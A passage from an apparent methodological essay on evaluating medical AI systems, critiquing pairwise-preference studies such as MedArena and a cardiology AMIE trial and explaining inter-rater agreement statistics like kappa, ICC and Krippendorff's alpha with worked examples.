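Most of the win rates are below 50%, probably because ties and "neither" votes count as non-wins. The top two models were too close to separate (p = 0.15). The paper's text ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro second, or first after the style adjustment, but the tables omit it, so that ranking must be based on few votes. The paper also gives three different ratings for the top model (1110, 1128 and 1139), though the differences are smaller than the margin of error.

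The makers of these models have since released several newer generations, so the leaderboard doesn't show which model a clinician should use today. MedArena also left out specialised tools such as OpenEvidence because it had no way to connect to them. Its rankings by specialty are even less reliable. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with eight wins in 13 comparisons, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 82%.

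Clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references and up-to-date guidelines. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians care about more than correctness. That is surely true, but the counts don't show that detail matters more to them than accuracy. If both models correctly explain how long to continue two blood-thinning drugs after a stent, clinicians must choose between them on other grounds. Clinicians who commented may also differ from the majority who didn't.

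To adjust for style, Wu and colleagues added five features to the Bradley–Terry model: length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. The odds of winning then depend on the gap in ratings plus a weighted sum of the differences in these features. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Length, headings and citations had no statistically significant effect, although preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others.

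After the adjustment, the top two models changed places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second from last, gained 50 points. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the rankings as stable because the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.96. Their conclusion that length does not meaningfully affect perceived quality is also too strong, since the estimated effect of length was positive and its interval included a moderate effect. It is also not obvious that an evaluator should remove every effect of style, because bold text that draws a doctor's eye to a maximum dose makes the answer better.

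### General cardiologists with and without AI

Physicians can also compare the work of two doctors, only one of whom used AI. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues did this in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), using the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, working from test reports and raw data such as heart scans. One of the two, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That cardiologist could ask AMIE questions and read its assessment, which it based on the text reports alone.

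One of three subspecialists in inherited heart disease then read both assessments in random order, without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE, and chose between them or declared a tie. The win differences and intervals below come from applying this section's formula to the reported percentages.

| Domain | Preferred with AI | Preferred without AI | Tie | Win difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
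| Whole assessment | 46.7% | 32.7% | 20.6% | 14 (−3 to 31) |
| Management plan | 45.8% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 16 (−0.3 to 32) |
| Further tests | 43.9% | 30.8% | 25.2% | 13 (−3 to 29) |

O'Sullivan and colleagues found no significant preference between the two answers on the likelihood of genetic disease, the decision to refer, the diagnosis, or further questions for the patient.

O'Sullivan and colleagues report the three preferences in the table as significant, with p = 0.02 for the whole assessment, yet all three intervals include zero. The discrepancy arises because their test compared 46.7% with 32.7% as if the figures came from two separate groups of 107 cases. Both figures come from the same 107 votes, and a vote for one side can't go to the other, so the gap between them is more variable than the test assumes. The reported p-value also appears to be one-sided. A two-sided test based on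 the win difference gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the preference for AI-assisted work is suggestive but not established.

The subspecialists also judged each assessment on its own, and these results are stronger. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the AI-assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones (p = 0.033), and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively (p = 0.0021). Here the researchers used a test designed for paired data. The difference in missing content would probably remain statistically significant after a moderate correction for clustering, but the difference in errors might not.

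Clustering is a concern with nine cardiologists and three judges. In the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, one cardiologist reported that AMIE saved more than half their time in 93% of cases, while another reported that it slowed them down in 70% of cases and produced clinically significant hallucinations in 30%. A different nine cardiologists could have produced quite different results. The judges also came from the institution where the researchers had refined AMIE's instructions, although other specialists had helped with that work.

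### OpenAI's comparison with physicians' answers

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement from June, compares physicians' replies to representative health conversations with those of several ChatGPT models. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians judged the replies on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above both the physicians and the older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs, ignored the local health system or failed to ask for information it needed.

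The panel reviewed 3,500 responses, but the text omits the number of conversations. The total could reflect 700 conversations with five responses each, or 350 with five responses each if two physicians reviewed every response. The text also omits the size of the panel, the share of ties, the agreement between reviewers and any margin of error. It is unclear whether reviewers chose between pairs of responses, because the panel "compared" them but the results describe how it "rated" them.

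The most important gap is that OpenAI doesn't say whether reviewers knew which replies came from a doctor. Hiding this would have been hard because doctors usually write much shorter answers than models do. This difference in length could also explain part of the completeness result, and may explain part of the physicians' low score on HealthBench Professional.

The panel may also have come from the group of more than 260 physicians OpenAI works with, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and whose feedback shapes how its models answer. If so, the panel was judging a model that OpenAI had developed partly to satisfy its members' preferences. The result is still plausible, but an outsider can't judge how large the model's advantage is, or how much of it would matter to a patient.

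### Unsafe winners, recognisable styles and long answers

If both systems fail to ask about warfarin but system A's plan is clearer every time, system A will win every comparison, with a win difference of 100 points, even though every winning answer could harm the patient. One MedArena user who uploaded a microscope image wrote that one model had described features that were not in the nerve cells and the other had mistaken brain tissue for liver. A forced choice would still have given one of these answers a win.

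In the cardiology trial, too, subspecialists preferred the AI-assisted assessments more often than the unassisted ones, but about one in eight of the assisted assessments contained a clinically significant error. Readers know the error rate only because the subspecialists also judged each assessment separately. Evaluators who use comparisons should likewise ask, for each answer separately, whether it would be safe to act on.

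A preference also depends on which answers are compared. As *SoK* points out, it doesn't provide a grade that still holds when the group of answers changes. A hospital that reads that a system was "preferred in 60% of comparisons" needs to know what it was compared with and whether those other answers were any good.

Citations can reveal which system wrote an answer even when both answers have the same layout, so Feng and colleagues showed two-thirds of their reviewers the text without citations and based their main results on those reviewers. Hiding citations protects the blinding but removes something doctors use to check an answer, so showing them to the remaining third was a good compromise. In the cardiology trial, the subspecialists commented that AI-assisted assessments were more comprehensive and sometimes too detailed, and these differences may have helped them guess which assessments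 were AI-assisted.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may contain more correct and relevant facts, or may only look more thorough. In Feng and colleagues' study, all four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. Reporting results separately for longer and shorter answers shows this pattern but not its cause. Rewriting the answers to reverse their relative lengths, as Yang and colleagues did, is more informative, though in medicine a physician would have to check that the rewriting had not added or removed anything that matters to the patient. Giving both systems the same word limit is simpler, but it shows how they perform under that limit, which may not be how clinicians will use them.

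## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two physicians can read the same plan for an 88-year-old's antibiotics and disagree about whether it is safe to follow. If this happens often, the result of an evaluation depends on which physicians took part, so evaluators should report inter-rater reliability along with the scores. The choice of statistic matters, because for the same 100 pairs of verdicts, one common statistic can be 0.92 and another 0.29.

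### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the simplest of these statistics:

pₒ = answers with matching verdicts / answers that both reviewers judged.

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even when reviewers pay no attention. If two reviewers each accept 90% of answers at random, they will both accept about 81% and both reject about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

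Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far reviewers improve on that kind of accidental agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find it, the evaluator multiplies the two reviewers' acceptance rates together, multiplies their rejection rates together, and adds the two products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

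As McHugh points out in a 2012 tutorial, pₑ is calculated as if reviewers guessed on every item, at rates that match their overall totals. Physicians who read the answers don't guess on every item, so kappa may subtract too much agreement as chance. McHugh recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

### When reviewers accept nearly everything

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 answers. They both accept 90 and both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. Each reviewer therefore accepts 94 answers and rejects 6, which gives

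pₑ = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

Now suppose the reviewers disagree just as often on a set with far more bad answers, so that they both accept 46 and both reject 46. Each accepts half of the answers, so pₑ falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.84.

| | Mostly acceptable answers | Evenly split answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept / both reject | 90 / 2 | 46 / 46 |
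| Only one reviewer rejects | 4 + 4 | 4 + 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on rejections | 33% | 92% |

PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is kappa recalculated as if chance agreement were always 50%. For yes/no verdicts the formula is

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1.

It is therefore percent agreement on a different scale and adds no information. Unlike kappa, it doesn't fall just because most answers are good, so comparing the two shows how much the mix of verdicts has lowered kappa.

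The last row of the table is the most useful one for safety. If *d* is the number of answers that both reviewers reject, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them rejects, agreement on rejections is

2d / (2d + b + c) = 4 / 12 = 33%.

In the first set, when one reviewer rejects an answer, the other rejects it only a third of the time. A hospital can use the 92% to estimate how often a second physician would have given the same verdict. But the 92% would badly mislead a hospital that wants to know whether one physician can be trusted to find the dangerous answers, which the 0.29 gives good reason to doubt. A reader who sees only the 0.29, though, can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about many answers or only about the few bad ones.

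The kappa of 0.29 is also imprecise, because it depends on the ten answers that at least one reviewer rejected. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.65, compared with about 0.73 to 0.95 for the evenly split set.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give a more extreme case. Two reviewers both accept 90 answers, and each rejects five that the other accepts, so they never agree on a rejection. Kappa is −0.05, but PABAK is 0.80. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised and which is less sensitive to the mix of verdicts. Here it is 0.895, close to the percent agreement of 90%, as they intend. But an evaluator who reported only the B-statistic would not show that the reviewers never agreed on a rejection.

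These problems also occur in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts of two veterinary eye specialists on whether dogs were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the data so that about half of the shared verdicts were failures. They kept the same seven disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

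One specialist was also stricter, failing seven dogs on that eye while the other failed two. With those totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.41, even if the stricter specialist had failed both dogs that the other failed. Kowalska and colleagues call this ceiling the maximum kappa. If the actual kappa is far below it, the reviewers disagreed about which dogs to fail as well as how many.

When raters give almost every case the same verdict, kappa can be near zero despite high agreement, and if all the verdicts are identical it is undefined. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters checked 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. On five other items every rater gave the same verdict every time, so expected agreement was also 100%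 and calculating kappa meant dividing zero by zero.

### Ten physicians and 200 questions

A German study from July 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues), provides unusually good data on agreement between physicians. The researchers asked five language models to complete medical exam sentences that each had one gap, so most answers were a word or a short phrase. Ten physicians then independently marked the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The researchers calculated agreement for all 45 pairs of physicians and averaged the results.

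| | Gemma 3 4B's answers | Gemma 3 27B's answers | Mean over all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 89.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| PABAK | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Only 13.6% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, the smaller of the two models in the table, were correct. The physicians agreed about its answers more often than about the larger model's, but kappa was slightly lower. With so many wrong answers, physicians would often have agreed just by marking nearly everything incorrect, and kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Neither statistic alone is enough to tell which model's answers were harder to judge.

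With mean agreement of 84.1%, replacing one physician's verdict on an answer with another's would change the verdict about one time in six. That is a lot for answers of a word or two, especially as the physicians could see a reference answer while they marked. Agreement on whole discharge summaries would probably be lower. The physicians neither trained together nor discussed their verdicts, and doing either might have raised agreement.

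Philipp and colleagues resampled only the questions, so the published intervals show how much the results might change with different questions but not with different physicians. The ten physicians were all investigators on the study and may not be typical of the profession.

### Ordered options and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 would count as just as bad a mismatch as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

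κ_w = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

To calculate each amount of disagreement, the evaluator takes every combination of two different scores, multiplies the number of answers with that combination by a penalty, and adds the results. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses diagnoses from two neurologists who each classified the same 149 patients in Winnipeg as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on the category for only 64 patients (43%). They were one category apart on another 64, two apart on 17 and three apart on four.

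| Weights | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 107.3 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 64 + 2 × 17 + 3 × 4 = 110 | 177.3 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic | 64 + 4 × 17 + 9 × 4 = 168 | 353.4 | 0.52 |

The expected figures come from the neurologists' totals in each category, as in ordinary kappa. Weighted kappa is higher here because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Whether such disagreements deserve partial credit is a clinical question. A disagreement between "certain" and "probable" may not change the treatment, but on a safety scale the step from "acceptable" to "dangerous" could matter more than all the other steps combined. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the scores, since the choice can more than double kappa.

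Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Krippendorff's alpha differs from weighted kappa mainly in allowing any number of reviewers and tolerating missing ratings, which is useful when physicians abstain or each read only some of the answers. It calculates the disagreement expected by chance from all the reviewers' pooled ratings instead of from each reviewer's own totals. The evaluator chooses a distance measure that suits the data. For yes/no verdicts every mismatch counts the same, while for numerical scores the usual distance is the squared difference.

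Alpha has the same problem with lopsided verdicts as kappa. Both are 0.29 in the example with 90 joint acceptances. In the German study, the mean alpha for correctness was 0.60, close to the mean kappa. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Alpha for these ratings was only 0.21, even though Philipp and colleagues used squared distances, which count a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" four times as much as a one-step difference. The physicians evidently agreed much better on whether an answer was correct than on how hard the question was.

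### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, evaluators mostly use the ICC. It divides the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between answers, differences in reviewers' leniency, and everything else, which counts as error. For one reviewer,

ICC = answers / (answers + leniency + error),

where each word stands for a variance. This version measures absolute agreement, meaning whether reviewers give the same score. A consistency ICC, the type in the PDSQI-9 study, leaves leniency out of the denominator. If one reviewer gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1.00 but the agreement ICC is 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking answers that all the reviewers scored, but not for applying a pass mark.

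Reporting both the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a simple way to detect reviewers who are stricter than others. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating and comparing the different versions, because a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC points to systematic differences between reviewers.

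The ICC can vary widely within one panel. In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a diabetes system, thirty senior clinicians scored six care plans for one patient with complicated diabetes, four from AI systems and two from physicians. The agreement ICC for a single expert ranged from 0.045 for the diagnosis to 0.771 for the appropriateness of the Western drug treatment. The approximate variances below, calculated from the published means, standard deviations and intervals, show why.

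| Dimension | Answers | Leniency | Error | ICC for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| Western drug treatment | 1.90 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.771 |

The experts' scores contained less error for diagnosis than for drug treatment. The ICC for diagnosis was low because the six diagnoses were about equally good, with average scores between 3.70 and 4.33, while some experts scored every plan more generously than others. For drug treatment, three plans averaged 1.6 or less and the other three averaged about 4, so the experts had a large difference to detect. A consistency ICC, which ignores differences in generosity, would raise the figure for diagnosis only to about 0.11. The ICCs for diagnosis and drug treatment are both rough estimates because they come from six plans. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability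 Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) recommends at least 30 varied items and three reviewers, and warns that a low ICC can simply mean that the items were too alike.

Conversely, adding some very bad answers raises the ICC. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports on 60 outpatient cases by 16 language models and 60 physicians. On most dimensions the ICC was higher for the models' reports than for the physicians', for example 0.908 against 0.667 for the choice of herbs. Xie and colleagues describe the ratings of the models as more consistent, but a few of the models performed terribly. One gave the same diagnosis to 42 of its 60 patients, and specialists can easily agree that this is wrong.

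Pooling groups of answers can also raise the ICC. For instructions on how to take the medicine, the ICC was 0.645 for the models' answers and 0.643 for the physicians' answers, but 0.748 for both together. Several models outscored the physicians by more than a point here, so pooling added a large difference between the groups. Evaluators comparing models with one another should therefore use the models-only figure.

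Each of these statistics suits a different kind of judgment.

| Judgments | Example | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two unordered or yes/no verdicts per answer | Whether an answer meets a rubric criterion | Percent agreement and kappa, with agreement on each verdict |
| Two ordered verdicts per answer | Choosing A, a tie or B | Weighted kappa |
| Several reviewers, with some ratings missing | Verdicts with abstentions | Krippendorff's alpha |
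| Numerical scores, especially if the evaluator will average them | Totals on a rating scale | ICC |

For yes/no verdicts, PABAK can accompany kappa but should not replace it.

### One reviewer or an average

All the figures that Xie and colleagues report are for the average of five specialists' scores. For models and physicians together, they range from 0.748 to 0.940, and the paper calls the scoring highly reliable overall. That may be fair for the averages, but the reliability of a single reviewer is lower, as it was for PDSQI-9. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier to find the reliability of an average, also works backwards. If the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *R*, one reviewer has a reliability of

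r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

For the lowest of these combined figures,

r = 0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748) = 0.37.

Differences between the reports therefore accounted for less than half of the variation in a single specialist's scores for those instructions. For the highest value, 0.940, the single-reviewer value is 0.76.

The diabetes study by Zhang and colleagues reports ICCs for both a single expert and the average of 30 experts, so we can check the formula against its data. The formula converts a single-expert ICC of 0.045 to 0.585 for the average, and 0.771 to 0.990. Both results match the published figures.

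Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a target *R*:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

| Reliability of one reviewer | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (diabetes diagnosis) | 50 | 85 | 191 |
| 0.37 (instructions for Chinese medicines) | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.57 (PDSQI-9 summaries) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.77 (diabetes drug treatment) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the formula gives an impractical number of reviewers, such as 85 physicians to score a diagnosis, the evaluator should first look at the variances. If the answers barely differ, harder cases will help more than extra reviewers. If the answers differ but reviewers interpret the scale in different ways, better anchors or training will probably help more.

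The evaluator also has to choose an ICC that fits the design. Koo and Li distinguish between studies in which every reviewer scores every answer and those in which different groups score different answers, such as the plan with twelve reviewers in four teams. In a split design, the ordinary calculation can't fully separate a team's leniency from the quality of the answers it received, so evaluators use a "one-way" ICC, which counts differences in leniency as error. When everyone scores everything, evaluators must decide whether the result should apply to other physicians like the reviewers ("random" reviewers) or only to those who took part ("fixed" reviewers). The ICC is the same number either way, but the interpretation differs. A hospital that will use its own physicians needs the "random" interpretation, which is reliable only to the extent that the panel resembles those physicians.

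### Ranking systems despite disagreement

Reviewers who often disagree about individual answers may still agree on which system is better. Item-level reliability refers to agreement on individual answers, while system-level reliability refers to agreement on how systems rank by average score.

Suppose 80% of system A's answers are acceptable and 60% of system B's are. Two physicians each judge 200 answers from each system, and each physician misjudges 15% of them at random. They will agree on only about 75% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.45. But each will accept about

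0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

of A's answers and 57% of B's. Their mistakes shrink the gap from 20 points to 14, but with 200 answers per system each physician would still put A ahead more than 99% of the time. The random mistakes on single answers largely cancel out in the averages.

If A's true rate were 80% and B's 76%, the expected gap would be less than three points. Each physician would put A ahead only about 73% of the time, even though agreement on single answers would be the same as before. System-level reliability therefore depends heavily on how far apart the systems' true rates are.

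In the German study, the three best models got 66%, 57% and 43% of the full set of 3,800 questions right, judged by the physicians' majority verdicts. Random disagreement at a kappa of 0.61 is very unlikely to reverse gaps that wide. The two weakest models scored 19.2% and 17.8%, and their intervals overlapped, so their order is uncertain. In the Chinese medicine study, the averaged scores were reliable on most dimensions, but the five leading models were too close to separate. Their average ranks ran from 4.34 to 5.28, while a significant difference required a gap of about 3.19. The models' order changed from case to case, so extra reviewers would have helped little and extra cases would have helped more.

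The diabetes study has the opposite imbalance, with 30 experts and one case. The average score for drug treatment has a reliability of 0.990, so another panel of similar experts would probably rank these six plans in much the same way. However, the scores are very weak evidence about the systems that wrote the plans, since each system produced only one plan for one patient. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to this scenario.

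Averaging also fails when reviewers' differences depend on which system they are scoring. If a reviewer takes half a point off every long answer and one system always writes long answers, that system's average drops by half a point whether there are 50 cases or 5,000. A second reviewer who likes long answers will consistently rank the systems in the opposite order. The radiologists and oncologists who compared impressions of CT scans differed in roughly this way, and more scans would not have resolved their disagreement. The next section explains how to find the cause of such a split.

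To check system-level reliability, an evaluator can calculate each system's average score from each reviewer and compare the reviewers' rankings of the systems. If no reviewer scored all the systems on enough cases, the evaluator can randomly split each case's reviewers into two groups and compare the two groups' rankings. Even perfect agreement on the ranking does not establish item-level reliability, which determines whether one physician can be relied on to approve a particular discharge summary.

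### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers use a word to describe a kappa value. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. In that example, changing the weights used to calculate kappa moves agreement on the same diagnoses from "fair" to "moderate".

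McHugh attributes the Landis and Koch scale to Cohen, considers it too lenient for health care, and regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. The German physicians' 0.61 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but "moderate" on McHugh's, according to the definitions in *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*.

McHugh's stricter scale reflects a sensible concern that poor data can lead to bad changes in practice, but part of the argument for it is wrong. McHugh treats 80% agreement as meaning that 20% of the data are erroneous, but agreement alone can't establish an error rate. If two reviewers disagree on 20% of answers and each answer has one correct verdict, at least one verdict is wrong in each disagreement, so at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. The true share could be much higher, because reviewers can also agree on a mistake.

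Koo and Li suggest a separate scale for the ICC: "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that. They say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and they apply the labels to the whole confidence interval instead of the single estimate. Even so, the lowest combined ICC in the Chinese medicine study would be "moderate" for the average of five specialists and "poor" for a single specialist, although both are calculated from the same scores.

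How much agreement is enough depends on how the evaluator will use the judgments, a point *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also makes. A single-reviewer ICC of 0.37 may be high enough to show that one system is far better than another over 300 cases, but it is too low for deciding which individual patients receive an AI-written letter. A kappa of 0.84 may still be too low if most of the disagreements concern lethal doses.

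### What to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, observes that many studies use the wrong statistic or leave out what readers need to interpret it. At a minimum, an evaluation should report:

- the number of cases, answers and reviewers, how many reviewers judged each answer, and whether the same people judged them all;
- whether the figures come from independent judgments made before any discussion, and how the evaluator handled abstentions and missing ratings;
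- the full counts for yes/no verdicts, or how often reviewers used each score on a scale;
- percent agreement together with a named chance-corrected statistic, including any weights or distances, for verdicts and ordered options;
- agreement on rejections separately, if the purpose is to find unsafe answers;
- for an ICC, whether it is one-way or two-way, treats reviewers as random or fixed, measures agreement or consistency, and applies to one reviewer or an average of a stated number;
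- a 95% interval for each statistic, calculated so that several judgments about the same case do not count as independent;
- separate results for each dimension, and for each group of answers if their quality differs greatly;
- each reviewer's average score for each system, if the evaluation ranks systems.

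## Finding out why physicians disagree and settling it

An agreement statistic shows how often reviewers disagree, but an evaluator also needs to know why, because different causes call for different remedies. If one physician overlooked a drug in the record, a colleague can point it out. If the case never mentions the patient's kidney function, the evaluator can add it. If two physicians know the same facts but weigh the risks differently, the evaluator should report both views.

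### Disagreement in clinical practice

Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study in which 115 US pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, working from one slide per case. Their diagnoses matched those of a three-expert panel 75.3% of the time overall, and 48% of the time for atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Working separately, the three experts all gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of the cases, and they settled the rest in meetings.

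The 75.3% figure is too low for everyday practice because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a follow-up estimate that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses. But it would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, giving a milder diagnosis 53.6% of the time and a more serious one 8.6% of the time.

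Pathologists also disagree with themselves. When 49 of them reread the same slides at least nine months later, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time, not much more than the 43% agreement on atypia between different pathologists. Two pathologists who disagree about such a slide may therefore not hold different views, since either might have given the other's diagnosis on another day.

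Psychiatrists, who have no slide to examine, agree much more on some diagnoses than on others. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested a new edition of the American manual of mental disorders at 11 centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, five had a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79, nine had 0.40 to 0.59, six had 0.20 to 0.39, and three fell below 0.20. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression.

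Agreement also varied between clinics that used the same written criteria. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Some of the disagreement in these trials may have come from patients describing their symptoms differently in the second interview, which can't happen when reviewers read the same AI answer.

Adding a category for the difficult cases did not help. Many depressed patients are also anxious, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* reports that the manual's developers left the criteria for depression unchanged and created separate diagnoses for the mixture. "Mixed anxiety and depression" had a kappa of 0. An evaluator who adds a "borderline" option to a safety scale runs a similar risk, because reviewers may disagree about what counts as borderline.

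### Where HealthBench's physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench's 60,896 physician judgments. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

Several likely explanations accounted for very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two specialties differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. A model using features such as answer length predicted which cases would split physicians only slightly better than guessing (0.58, against 0.50 for guessing), and one using embeddings of the whole text did no better than guessing. With these methods, at least,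 an evaluator can't identify the contested cases in advance and send only those to extra reviewers.

Missing information was the clearest cause they found. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the conversation by type of uncertainty.

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing or wording ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
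| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing information has a larger effect on disagreement than the share of variation it explains suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. If missing information had caused no extra disagreements, the rate in these 8,526 cases would have been about 13.3% instead of 19.2%, a drop of nearly a third. This estimate may be too high, because physicians probably judged the conversations with missing information against different criteria, such as whether the answer asked for the missing facts. Cases about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of the seven groups in the dataset, at 30.0%.

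The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so the result for uncertain medicine doesn't show that they agree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Two physicians who would treat the 88-year-old's pneumonia differently can still agree that an answer presents both options fairly.

### What the 81.8% contains

In the main result of the analysis, the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the met/not-met labels, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual, the remaining 81.8%, as case-level. They interpret it as noise in physicians' judgment and conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case.

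The residual also contains differences between cases, because their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and two physicians both mark the first "met" and the second "not met". The physicians agree completely, yet the difference between the two answers goes into the residual.

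The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual is agreement of this kind. If physicians marked criteria at random, with 77% met, two of them would disagree on

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4%

of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so chance-corrected agreement is

1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36.

For yes/no labels, this is also roughly the share of the variation that two physicians judging the same case have in common. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points, and the other 20 or so must come from both physicians recognising the same differences between answers.

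| Source of variation | Published | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' overall leniency | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Differences between answers that both physicians recognised | part of the 81.8% | 21% |
| Individual disagreement and inconsistency | part of the 81.8% | 61% |

About a quarter of the residual is therefore agreement, although some of that could be mistakes both physicians made. Disagreement is still the largest part, and a kappa-like figure of 0.36 is low for judgments that most benchmark users rely on without checking.

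The 2.4% shows that few physicians were much stricter than others overall, but it doesn't show that physicians are interchangeable. A physician who is strict about doses and relaxed about tone may have the same pass rate as a colleague with the opposite habits, and the two will often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found slight evidence of this when they allowed physicians to differ in how they applied each criterion. The share attributed to the criterion alone fell by half.

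The data can't show how much of the 61% is a real difference of opinion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so when they disagreed there was no majority to show which view was more common. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell firm disagreements from arbitrary ones. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on pathologists' repeat readings of atypia, but that is a guess from a hard category in a different task. Having each physician regrade a few dozen cases some weeks later would give a real estimate with little extra work.

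### What counts as an error

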